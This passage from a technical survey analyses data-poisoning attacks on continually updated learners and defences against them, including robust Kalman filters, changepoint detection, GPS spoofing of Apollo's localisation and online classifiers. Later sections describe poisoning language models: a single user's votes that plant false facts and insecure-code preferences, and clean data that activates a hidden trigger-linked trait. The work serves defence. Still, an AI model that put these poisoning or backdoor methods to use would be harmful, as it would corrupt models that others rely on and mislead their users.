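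In the rare-attack tests, the attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random. On CIFAR-100, the attack added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image. On CIFAR-10, the learner flagged a task if its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. Task-to-task verification detected every attack on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it kept accuracy close to that of a model trained without an attack. Ordinary EWC learned more slowly under attack.

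On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed fairly stable even without the defence, so an operator who watched only accuracy could have missed the poisoning. The detection scores, however, showed clear peaks.

iCaRL, which mixes a few stored examples of each class into every new task, resisted the rare attacks better than EWC did because the stored examples were clean. But when the attacker poisoned every CIFAR-100 task with carefully directed noise and a budget of M = 2,000, iCaRL did much worse than the methods that penalise movement. The new defence reduced the loss of accuracy. It also learned faster than EWC in a small synthetic regression with eight weights and ten tasks.

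These tests were easy for the detector in two ways. With ten attacks placed at random among 100 tasks, there is only about a 7% chance of three in a row, so the tests barely measured how the detector handles consecutive attacks. The researchers also shuffled the images first, so the honest tasks all came from the same distribution. The detector never had to distinguish an attack from a real change in the data, which would also have raised the score it computes.

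### How long to wait before accepting a change

A filter that handles both faults and real jumps, such as Ruckdeschel's hybrid, needs a delay because a single strange reading could be either.

The hybrid runs Ruckdeschel's clipped filter in parallel with a second filter, which Ruckdeschel calls "hysteric". The second filter clips the estimated measurement error instead of the correction, so it follows large movements in the readings almost completely. The hybrid normally reports the clipped filter's estimate. If at least four of the last five residuals exceed a threshold that clean data would exceed only 1% of the time, the hybrid replaces its estimates for those five steps with the hysteric filter's and continues from there.

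The switch helps the hybrid follow real jumps, but an attacker can also exploit it. Moving the clipped reservoir filter's estimate by 100 units takes about 700 false readings in a row. With the hybrid, four readings about 100 units above the true level would trigger the switch, and the estimate would then move nearly all the way to them.

An attacker may not have to fill the delay. Ruckdeschel simulated a run with several false observations and two real changes, in which a single false observation fell in the middle of a real trend. The hybrid had just switched to following the data closely, so it followed the false value too. Its mean squared error was 7.78, or 1.31 with that time step left out. A filter based on medians had an error of 1.53 with the step included. An attacker who knows when a real change is under way, such as the release of a new version of a software library, could time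 false data to coincide with it.

*Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter* describes CE-BASS, a filter that keeps several explanations of the data at once. Each is a hypothesis about which observations were faulty and which changes were real, and an ordinary Kalman filter computes the resulting estimate. CE-BASS gives more weight to explanations that predict the data better.

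In an example with a sudden jump, CE-BASS at first treated a fault and a real change as about equally likely, then identified the correct explanation after one more observation. A change in trend took longer to detect, about 20 observations, because its effect on the readings builds up gradually. The estimate of exactly when the trend changed remained uncertain for some time after that.

The filter's quick decision about jumps relies on faults being independent. Suppose the filter assigns faults and jumps each a probability of 1 in 100 per step. After two strange readings that agree, a single jump is a hundred times more likely than two separate faults, even before accounting for how unlikely separate faults are to have similar values. A coordinated attacker can make false readings agree, so two might be enough to make the filter accept a false jump. The paper's simulations do not test this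 case because their anomalies were hundreds of steps apart.

### The shortest run that counts as change

Change detection makes the waiting time explicit. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, divide a series into segments with a constant level in each. Among all possible divisions, their method chooses the one with the smallest total of

(loss within the segments) + β × (number of segments),

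where the penalty β discourages unnecessary changes. One of their examples is a probe that measures rock as a drill descends. A new layer of rock changes the readings for good, while a malfunction produces a short run of very low values.

Huber's loss does not work well here. It limits the pull of a strange reading, but the loss keeps growing with the residual. Eventually the total penalty is lower if that reading gets its own segment, even though this adds two changes. With a threshold of 1.5 and a penalty per change of β = 18.4 (twice the natural logarithm of 10,000), this happens once a single reading is about 13 units from the rest. Theorem 2.1 shows that every loss that increases without limit has the same problem.

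Fearnhead and Rigaill therefore recommend squared error capped at a maximum loss L per observation. Every segment must then contain more than β/L observations, because a shorter one cannot reduce the total loss enough to offset its penalty. They note that the method resists extreme outliers unless these cluster at similar values for longer than the minimum segment length. An attacker can arrange such a cluster.

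With a ceiling of 9 and β = 18.4, the minimum is three observations. If the latest three readings are all 100 units too high, treating them as faults adds 27 to the objective, while starting a new segment adds only 18.4. The method therefore reports a change to the false level.

The operator can require a longer run by raising β, but this also makes the filter slower to detect real change. The table gives approximate figures for a stream whose old level is well known.

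| Penalty β | False readings needed to fake a large jump | Honest readings needed to detect a real one-unit change |
|---|---|---|
| 18.4 | 3 | 20 |
| 180 | 21 | 190 |

Raising the penalty makes the attack take seven times as long, but the learner then needs nearly ten times as much honest data to recognise a modest change. The attacker in the table also has an advantage, because it can make false readings as extreme and consistent as it likes.

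*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) uses the same kind of loss to detect changes as data arrive. This makes detection faster to compute, but someone must still decide how many consistent readings count as a change.

A guarantee for change detection needs some limit on how tightly the attacker can group false data. Bhatt, Fang and Li (2022), in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination*, assume the corrupted share stays below a fixed level in every stretch longer than a certain minimum. They also exclude an attacker who uses knowledge of the whole dataset to hide the changes. Under these assumptions, their method compares robust averages of the observations before and after each point, and finds the true changes with a probability that approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

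Under such a limit, an attacker can still choose the moments but cannot fill a long window. An operator cannot confirm from the data alone that the limit holds, because a window full of consistent false readings looks the same as a window of true readings after a real change. The operator would have to enforce the limit by other means, such as capping the share of each window that any one contributor can supply.

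## What have attacks on continually updated systems achieved in tests?

Researchers have attacked several learners that already limit the effect of each observation, using many permitted observations planned together. The limits were rejection rules and bounds on the inputs, not WoLF or a Huber filter, so these tests are only indirect evidence about bounded-influence filters.

### A detector that learns what normal traffic looks like

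One kind of intrusion detector for web servers treats each incoming request as a point in space. It raises an alarm when a request lies outside a radius r around the average of recent requests. Because normal traffic changes, the detector moves this centre towards every request it accepts. To get a malicious request past the detector, an attacker can first send harmless ones that drag the centre towards it.

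Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move the detector's centre. In the version easiest to analyse, a request x moves the centre from c to c + (x − c)/n, where n is the size of the detector's memory. This is the reservoir filter's update with a gain of 1/n, plus hard rejection, so no request can move the centre by more than r/n, where r is the radius of the accepted region. The best attack puts every request just inside the edge of that region, on the side nearest the target.

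If the attacker sends all the traffic, i requests move the centre by i/n radii. If the detector never discards old data, they move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving the centre by five radii then takes at least 147n requests instead of 5n, but the detector gradually stops adapting to changes in normal traffic.

Honest traffic limits how far the attacker can move the centre. Suppose a share ν of the requests comes from the attacker, at random times. Once the centre has moved by D radii, the attacker's requests push it outwards with average strength ν, and honest requests pull it back with average strength (1 − ν)D. The push and pull balance at D = ν/(1 − ν).

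| Attacker's share of the traffic | Limit on the average displacement, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 15% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The table assumes the detector accepts every honest request, even after its centre has moved. Without that assumption, the attacker could make the detector reject honest requests. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that returns the detector to a safe earlier version and pauses learning for a while if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. With this rule, the displacement is at most (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). At a 15% share and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this bound is 0.182 radii instead of 0.176.

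The theory was tested on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of known exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

The cap worked as designed here and made small shares of malicious traffic harmless as long as the attacker's requests were mixed at random with everyone else's. But if the attacker chooses the timing, the formula for full control implies that about 180 uninterrupted requests would be enough for any of the 20 exploits, given a memory of 1,000 requests. That is 0.018% of a day's traffic on a server that handles a million requests a day, although sending 180 in a row would be difficult on a busy site because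 other users' requests would arrive in between.

### A vehicle that rejected its honest sensor

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested GPS spoofing on an actual Kalman filter, the one that estimates position in Apollo, the self-driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. In GPS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals that are stronger than the real ones, so that a receiver computes a position the attacker has chosen. Apollo combines GPS with other sensors, and engineers had generally expected vehicles that do this to resist spoofing.

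The filter receives a GPS position once a second and a position from a laser scanner (LiDAR) five times a second. The software calculates the LiDAR position by matching the scans to a detailed map. Motion sensors track movement between these updates. Before using any position, the filter compares the residual with its total predicted spread and treats the position as an outlier if the residual is too large.

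The researchers searched for the most damaging false GPS positions over ten-second stretches of driving. On an artificial drive with no sensor noise, the false positions never moved the estimated position by more than 8 centimetres. In 76% of the stretches from a real recording, the error stayed below the 90 centimetres needed to take a vehicle off a local road. But in 14% it exceeded two metres, and in all of these it grew exponentially.

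Shen and colleagues traced the difference to periods when the filter was unsure of its position. The error then builds up as follows:

1. Sensor noise or a poor match to the map raises the filter's uncertainty, the LiDAR's reported uncertainty, or both.
2. The gain for GPS rises, so a false position that passes the outlier test moves the estimate further than usual.
3. The less certain LiDAR positions correct only part of the error before the next false position arrives.
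4. Eventually the estimate is so far from the LiDAR positions that they fail the outlier test, and the spoofed GPS becomes the dominant source of position.

They call this a take-over. It is the same lock-out that the reservoir calculation predicts for hard rejection, but in an industrial system where an honest sensor reports five times as often as the false one.

An attacker outside the vehicle cannot read the filter's uncertainty but can infer it from how the vehicle moves. In the researchers' attack, a following car applies a small false displacement, watches the victim's response, and increases the displacement only when an unusually strong response suggests that the filter's uncertainty has grown. The table gives success rates for attacks lasting up to two minutes.

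| Attack | Vehicle leaves the road | Vehicle enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions, Apollo recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Planned attack, same recording | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Planned attack, lowest rate among six recordings | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |
| Planned attack, settings chosen on other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |

The second and third rows use the best attack settings for each recording, which a real attacker would not know in advance, so the last row is a fairer estimate. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

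The first two rows are the most useful for judging a cap, because the filter, the outlier test and the drive were the same in both. The outlier test stopped nearly all the attacks that used random positions of up to ten metres, but almost none of the planned ones. Two less accurate filters also rejected outliers, but random positions still took the vehicle off the road in over 95% of attempts.

These results come from recordings and simulations, not from a real vehicle under attack. For five of the six recordings, the researchers had no LiDAR map and assumed the LiDAR always reported the true position, which should have made the attack harder. The attacker also has to track the victim precisely. When the position and uncertainty errors in the spoofed signals were three times the expected size, the attack's success rate fell to 84% for making the vehicle leave the road and 74% for making it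 enter the oncoming lane. Adding Apollo's steering to the test made little difference, and in a full simulation the vehicle hit a barrier or a stop sign.

The study does not show whether clipping would have prevented the take-over. A clipped filter would have kept using the LiDAR positions, which arrived five times as often as the false GPS positions. But the filter also gives the LiDAR less weight when its reported uncertainty is high, so the attacker would still have had an advantage at those times.

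Later work mostly tries to add evidence that a GPS attacker does not control. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) still describes the 2020 attack as the only one known to defeat this kind of sensor fusion in highly automated vehicles, and uses lane detection as a defence. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the vehicle's position in its lane according to a camera with its position according to a map. The method was tested in a simulator and on a public dataset. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) combines LiDAR with Chimera, a scheme for checking that GPS signals are genuine.

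These are research proposals, and none is evidence that Baidu has changed its filter. Detecting an attack would also not be enough to make the vehicle safe. Shen and colleagues point out that the vehicle would still lack a reliable position and might stop in the middle of a highway.

### Classifiers that learn one example at a time

Unlike a false position, which affects one vehicle for a few minutes, a false training example can change every later decision a model makes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied logistic regression classifiers that take one gradient step per example. They used four tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and filtering spam. The attacker knew the whole stream of 400 examples and could alter a limited number of them.

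This learner had a cap on how far one example could move its weights, although the researchers did not describe it as one. In logistic regression, a step can be no longer than the learning rate times the length of the input, and every input had to lie within a fixed box. In the digit task, which used 50 numbers per image, that limited the length of an input to about 7.1. With a constant learning rate of 0.005, one example could therefore move the weights by at most about 0.035, apart from a small routine shrinkage.

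Attacks that took account of the order of the data did more damage than attacks that ignored it or only reversed some labels. Their best timing depended on the learning rate and the attacker's goal. Attacks meant to spoil the final model concentrated on the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, which is consistent with the idea of effective memory. Attacks meant to cause errors throughout the stream usually did better when they started early, because an early change had longer to do harm.

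When the learning rate fell quickly, the attacks concentrated on the start in both cases, and the learner was more vulnerable. In the digit task, the rate fell from 0.25 at the first example to 0.0006 at the last, so the model depended heavily on its first few examples. Later honest data could hardly correct their effect, which means a falling learning rate protects a model only if its early data were clean.

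In a follow-up study of defences, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) let the attacker add examples anywhere in the stream and asked how many it would take to bring the model close to a chosen target. In what they call the easy regime, a simple attack does this quickly. In the hard regime, no number of permitted examples is enough, and some cases fall between the two.

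A limit R on the length of the input, which with logistic loss caps every step at ηR, is always in the easy regime. If λ is the length of the target weight vector and ε the permitted distance from it, the simple attack needs about

C · log(λ/ε)

examples. For small R, the factor C grows roughly as 1/(ηR). Halving the cap therefore about doubles the number of examples needed but never makes the attack impossible. The operator cannot keep lowering R either, because a very low limit also rejects the honest data.

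To reach the hard regime, a defence must restrict the direction of the updates. With labels of +1 and −1, each example moves the weights by a positive multiple of its label times its input. If all permitted moves lie in a convex region that the direction from the starting model to the target never meets, no combination of them can lead to the target. The Slab defence can achieve this by rejecting inputs that lie too far from the centre of their class, measured along the line joining the two class centres.

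In tests on medical data, film reviews and two sets of images, the Slab defence could be in the hard regime while still accepting 70 to 80% of honest examples. Its advantage depends on the strong assumption that the attacker cannot touch the clean data from which Wang and colleagues calculated the class centres. A detector that recalculates its centre from the stream, like the one Kloft and Laskov attacked, lacks that protection.

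They also tested attackers who control a random 10% of the stream and want as many errors as possible along the way. The damage depended on how easily honest data could repair the model. Two theoretical examples, both with inputs of length at most 1 and a learning rate of 1, give an idea of the range:

- If the input is a single number, either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign, the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the honest examples.
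- If there are 10,000 input dimensions and each honest example concerns only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

Both cases have the same limit on input length, but in the second an honest example corrects only one weight, while a false one can change all of them at once. The experiments followed the same pattern, with errors lowest on the medical data, which had nine dimensions, and highest on the film reviews. With weak defences, the number of honest reviews the learner misclassified exceeded the number of false examples the attacker had sent.

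All of these classifiers were linear and had no real drift to follow. More recent tests, such as Hu and Duan's 2026 experiments on image classifiers, have extended this work to neural networks and whole poisoned tasks.

### What one user's votes can teach a chatbot

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could harm a chatbot trained on users' votes, despite being unable to write its answers or outvote everyone else. The attacker can only send prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker words a prompt so that the model is about equally likely to give a true answer or a false one, and then rewards the false one.

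The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and simulated user feedback. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The researchers trained the model with KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative votes, and then asked it questions that did not contain the attacker's special wording.

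Before training, the model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it chose the claim in 51% or 65%, depending on whether the attacker's prompts had also included the question. For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In a coding task where one option switched off a security check, the trained model chose that option 53% of the time.

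The attack was much less reliable when the model had to write its own answers. The model produced the insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but the false facts and the fake news had almost no effect in runs with up to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, coding assistants are among the more exposed systems.

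The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed close to its original level, so a check of overall ability before release would probably have missed the change.

Adding ordinary feedback did not weaken the attack much. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. This finding is consistent with the reservoir calculations, because very little of the ordinary feedback is likely to have concerned the false claims. As with the obscure software library in the Tab example, the attacker probably supplied most of the evidence on the subject.

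The study describes no cap on the influence of an example or a user, but KTO's loss limits part of each vote's effect. It passes the vote through an S-shaped curve, and the slope of the curve sets the strength of the vote's pull on the model. The pull is strongest when training has not yet made the answer much more or less likely, and it fades on either side, much like a redescending response. Hillel and colleagues chose prompts near the point where the pull is strongest. KTO also multiplies the pull by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which has no limit, so the loss alone does not bound the whole step.

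A cap on each example's gradient might therefore have weakened the attack, but there is no obvious reason the poisoned votes had to produce unusually large gradients. The training method clearly matters too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was only 11% in two-option questions and 5% in written answers. The researchers did not attack a live service, and commercial systems may filter or limit votes in ways the simulation did not include.

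### When clean data strengthen the poison

In every case so far, honest data either weakened the attack or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that honest data can also make an attack work.

Their main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a model can pick up a trait from the output of a closely related model, even if the trait does not appear in that output. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German.

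Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many produced German in at most 4% of answers.

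The size of the effect also depended on the proportion of poisoned lists. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the share of German answers to Michael peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. It fell to zero when all the lists were poisoned, so an operator who tested the poisoned data separately would have found nothing wrong.

The effect is not limited to number lists or to language. The table shows three other experiments.

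| What the poisoned data could teach | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| A 19th-century persona, from old bird names | at most 10% | 72% |
| Misaligned answers, from examples of cheating on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7 when a white patch is present | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, clean examples replaced some of the poisoned ones, so the total stayed the same. The effect there is modest, because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. In the digit experiment, the extra clean images showed the same digits as the poisoned ones, but without the patch and with correct labels. Adding the same number of images of other digits instead lowered the error rate slightly, to 6.2%.

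Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example shows the trait and has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael). Because the two features always appear together, it is impossible to tell from the poisoned examples alone which one predicts the trait. The penalty that keeps the weights small leads the model to link the trait mainly to the task, which is the larger feature. Clean examples have the task without the trait, so to fit them as well, the model has to link the trait to the name instead.

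The fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains only the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists a weight on the task and on the name, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. With q = 1 and the values that the researchers use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the fitted weights are as follows:

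| Training data | Weight on the task | Weight on the name |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 clean examples | 0 | 0 |
| Both together | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Adding the separate effects on the name would give 0.03, but the joint effect is 0.76.

A Kalman filter that assumes a constant state computes this same fit, so the result applies to filters too. If the filter receives the poisoned examples first, it gives the name a weight of only 0.03, and its covariance matrix keeps the sum of the two weights close to 1. As the clean examples arrive, the filter lowers the weight on the task and raises the weight on the name to compensate. The clean examples therefore cause nearly all of the harmful change. No single one moves the weight on the name by more than about 0.0006, so a cap would have to be extremely tight to have any effect.

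Multiplying the cap by the number of false observations therefore does not always bound the damage, because the product covers only the shifts that those observations cause directly. In the reservoir example, honest readings could only pull the estimate back towards the true level. When a model has several weights, however, honest observations can move some of those weights further in the attacker's direction.

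How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The attack also needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to work on Qwen3-8B. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait without any clean data, which the regression model does not explain.

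The choice of optimiser mattered too. Gemma learned to answer in German when trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, but never when trained with plain gradient descent. In the bird-name experiment, Qwen3-8B learned the persona with plain gradient descent but did not tie it to the name. These experiments fine-tuned models on fixed datasets, usually with several passes over the data. Clarke and colleagues did not compare any training methods designed to limit the influence of individual examples, so whether a bounded update on a live stream would weaken the effect is untested.

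## Which defences judge observations together or by their source?

A cap treats each observation separately, but a coordinated attack is often easier to detect from what many observations have in common or from who sent them. Worked figures below that have no cited source are original calculations.

### A shared push in many dimensions

Suppose each observation is a list of 10,000 numbers, such as the gradient of a small network. In honest lists, every number is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An attacker supplies 10% of the lists and sets every number in them to 1. No single number looks odd, because 16% of honest numbers are at least that high. Each of the attacker's lists has a Euclidean length of √10,000, or 100, which is also typical of an honest list.

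Huber's method, applied to each coordinate with a threshold of 1.5, never clips these values. Its estimate is about 0.11 too high in every coordinate, which across 10,000 coordinates gives a total error of 0.11 × √10,000, or about 11 units.

Clipping the whole list at a length of 100 doesn't help, because none of the false lists is longer than that. Clipping every list to a length of 1 also leaves an error of about 11, because the false lists all point in the same direction, while the honest ones point in random directions and largely cancel out. Gradient clipping in neural networks therefore has the same weakness.

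Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that the coordinate-wise median can have an error of order ε√d, where ε is the corrupted share of the data and d is the number of dimensions. So can the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. For Gaussian data, the best possible error is of order ε, whatever the dimension. Tukey's generalisation of the median achieves this but is extremely slow to compute. *Robustness Meets Algorithms*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports no known case of anyone computing it for a moderate-sized dataset with more than six dimensions.

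Spectral filtering avoids the problem by measuring how widely the data spread in each direction. If a share ε of the data shifts the average by δ in some direction, those observations must lie about δ/ε out in that direction, which adds about ε(δ/ε)², or δ²/ε, to the variance there. In the example, each coordinate has a variance of 0.99, which looks clean, but the variance along the direction in which all the coordinates rise together is about 901.

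The filter works in three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the batch has the largest variance (the top eigenvector of its covariance matrix).
2. If that variance is close to what honest data would produce, return the average.
3. Otherwise, remove the observations that lie furthest out in that direction and go back to step 1.

The filter may remove some honest observations, but a suitable cutoff ensures that it removes more false ones. If honest data have a known covariance and Gaussian-like tails, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.15 at ε = 10%, ignoring constants. This bound holds even if the attacker inspects the whole batch before choosing which observations to replace.

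The attacker's best response is a smaller push. If the filter tolerates an extra variance of 0.2, a hidden shift can be at most about √(0.1 × 0.2), or 0.14, compared with 11 before. In simulations with 10% false data, *Robustness Meets Algorithms* reports that the filter's error stayed roughly constant as the dimension grew, while every other method's error rose, one of them only slightly.

However, the method needs a large batch, because a small one has high variance in some directions purely by chance. The theorem requires on the order of d/ε² observations, or a million in this example. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the requirement to this level and described the data and computing needs of the original algorithms as prohibitive. For a network with a billion weights, even the reduced requirement would be a hundred billion examples per batch. In a one-dimensional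 problem like the reservoir, the filter has no clear advantage over clipping because there is only one direction to check.

An attacker who chooses the timing can also put a month's supply of false data into one batch and become the majority there.

Finally, the method assumes that honest data have no unusual directions. Data from people who use a new software library may all push the model the same way, and the filter could mistake this for a coordinated attack. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, found a similar problem in simpler rules that favour the middle of the data. They used these rules to train models on handwritten digits, with half the examples in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. Even with no attacker present, the models learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

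### Filtering a stream in one pass

The spectral filter has to examine the same batch repeatedly, which a system with little storage cannot do. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that reads each observation once. Earlier methods of comparable accuracy needed memory that grew with the square of the number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, they had to store about a hundred million numbers, while the new method stores about ten thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors.

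The method saves memory by storing filters instead of data. A simple filter consists of a direction and a cutoff, so it takes little more space than one observation. In each round, the method applies the existing filters to new observations and uses the observations that pass to find the next filter. It needs only a few rounds. This works because each stretch of the stream has the same statistical properties as the last.

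Drift breaks that assumption. The method's theorem for Gaussian-like data also requires on the order of d²/ε² observations, or ten billion in the example. The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses one contaminated distribution and that every observation is drawn independently from it, so it doesn't cover a burst of poisoned observations.

For linear regression, the same approach tolerates false inputs as well as false outputs, with an error of order √ε. This guarantee assumes that honest inputs are Gaussian, so no subject is so rare that a few false examples can dominate it. It therefore does not contradict the impossibility result of Chen and colleagues for corrupted inputs.

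### One update per batch

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a table of the long-term reward to expect from each action in each situation. Ordinary Q-learning updates the table after every step. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, studied Q-learning when each reward is false with probability ε. Their method keeps the past rewards for each entry, takes a trimmed mean and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. They prove an error of order √ε and show that no method can avoid an error of this size. The error is larger than the usual ε because genuine rewards may occasionally be enormous, which makes false ones harder to detect.

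This guarantee weakens for table entries that the learner rarely visits. In a second paper, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), Maity and Mitra remove this dependence on visit frequency by updating the table only once per batch. For each entry, the learner uses half of the batch's rewards to set lower and upper cutoffs, then clips the other half at those cutoffs and averages the clipped rewards. With a million steps and a discount factor of 0.5 (a reward one step later counts half as much), the theory requires 56 batches of about 18,000 steps. Each update moves an entry about halfway to its new value.

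In the researchers' simulations, the false rewards were −1,000,000 or lower. Ordinary Q-learning failed, while the batched method stayed close to the correct values. Such rewards are easy to recognise, so the theorem is better evidence about careful attackers than the simulations are.

The theorem lets the attacker choose the false values but not their timing. Suppose the learner visits one entry about once in 1,000 steps, or 18 times per batch. An attacker who can wait for those visits needs to corrupt only ten of them, less than 0.06% of the batch, to control most of the data for that entry. Batching also means the learner does not react until the batch ends, and this version has to store every reward until then.

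### Comparing the examples within a task

In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that compares examples with the same label. A backdoor attack teaches a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, such as a white patch in the corner of an image. In the test, the attacker added the trigger to 5% of the training images in each task and changed their labels.

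The defence uses a fixed, pretrained network to turn every image into a list of features. It splits each class into two groups by similarity and treats the tighter group as suspicious, since images with the same trigger tend to resemble one another. It then trains a small module for the new task on the other images, and restores suspicious ones if it can assign them a credible new label. Lin and colleagues added these parts one at a time in tests on CIFAR-100.

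| Parts of the defence in use | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Discard suspicious images | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| Also train first on the images kept | 61.8% | 1.2% |
| Also relabel and restore some images | 90.7% | 1.5% |
| Also choose each image's module by similarity | 90.2% | 0.07% |

In a separate comparison over three runs, relabelling suspicious data made little difference to accuracy, which was 91.4% without relabelling and 91.2% with it. The table suggests that discarding suspicious data greatly reduces accuracy and that relabelling recovers most of the loss, but the large jump it shows may have another cause. In the three-run comparison, the defence as a whole reduced the attack's success rate from 27.5% to about 0.1%.

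None of the three attacks was designed to defeat this defence. An attacker could try to vary the trigger so that the false images no longer form a tight group. The defence also accepts any class with fewer than ten examples without checking it, so it does not protect rare subjects.

### Giving less weight to unusual inputs

A contextual bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses from a set of options and sees only the result of its choice, like a website choosing which advertisement to show. In the linear version, a list of d features x describes each option, and the average reward is a fixed weighted sum of those features. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees both the choice and the genuine reward before deciding whether to change the reward, but who cannot change the features.

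Their learner first measures its uncertainty about the chosen option,

u = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where Σ summarises the inputs seen so far. An input unlike the earlier ones has a high u and a lot of leverage. The learner then gives the observation the weight

w = min(1, α/u)

in a weighted least-squares fit. If the attacker changes the reward by c, the effect on the fit, relative to the learner's uncertainty, is at most w·u·|c|. This never exceeds α|c|, however unusual the input. If the changes add up to C in total, their combined effect is at most αC, so this limit covers the sum as well as each observation.

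When the learner knows C and sets α accordingly, the regret after K rounds is of order d√K + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a total corruption of 20, the two terms are 1,000 and 200. An earlier bound of order dC√K would give 20,000 for the corruption alone, which exceeds the largest possible regret if each bad choice adds at most one unit of regret.

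This weight is similar to Mallows's, but it rises as the learner gathers more data of the same kind. Suppose there is one feature, x is always 1, Σ starts at 1, and α = 0.1. The first observation then has a weight of 0.1, and the weight reaches 1 after about 180 observations. The learner is therefore slow to learn about new subjects, even when the data isn't poisoned.

The guarantee depends on the size of the changes, so a single false reward of 1,000 uses up a corruption total of 1,000. An operator would need a separate limit on rewards. If the corruption total, C, is unknown, the method of He and colleagues keeps its ordinary regret only while C is at most √K, where K is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds of clicks worth 1 each, the limit is 100 false clicks, or 1% of the rounds, and for a million rounds it falls to 0.1%. They prove that above √K, any learner with near-optimal results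 on clean data can suffer regret in proportion to K. The result also requires the correct weights to stay fixed, so it does not cover drift.

### Limiting each account

None of the defences so far use the source of the data. Even with a cap on each observation, an attacker can shift the estimate a long way by sending many false ones. A limit on each source addresses this weakness more directly. In the reservoir filter, twenty false readings in a row shift the estimate by 2.9 units. If no source may shift it by more than 0.29 units within the filter's effective memory, the attacker needs ten sources to cause the same shift.

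For a coding assistant, the simplest version is to count only one response per account on each subject. In the Tab example, a single account could then raise the obscure library's acceptance rate only from 20% to about 20.1%, because it could no longer supply all seventy fake acceptances.

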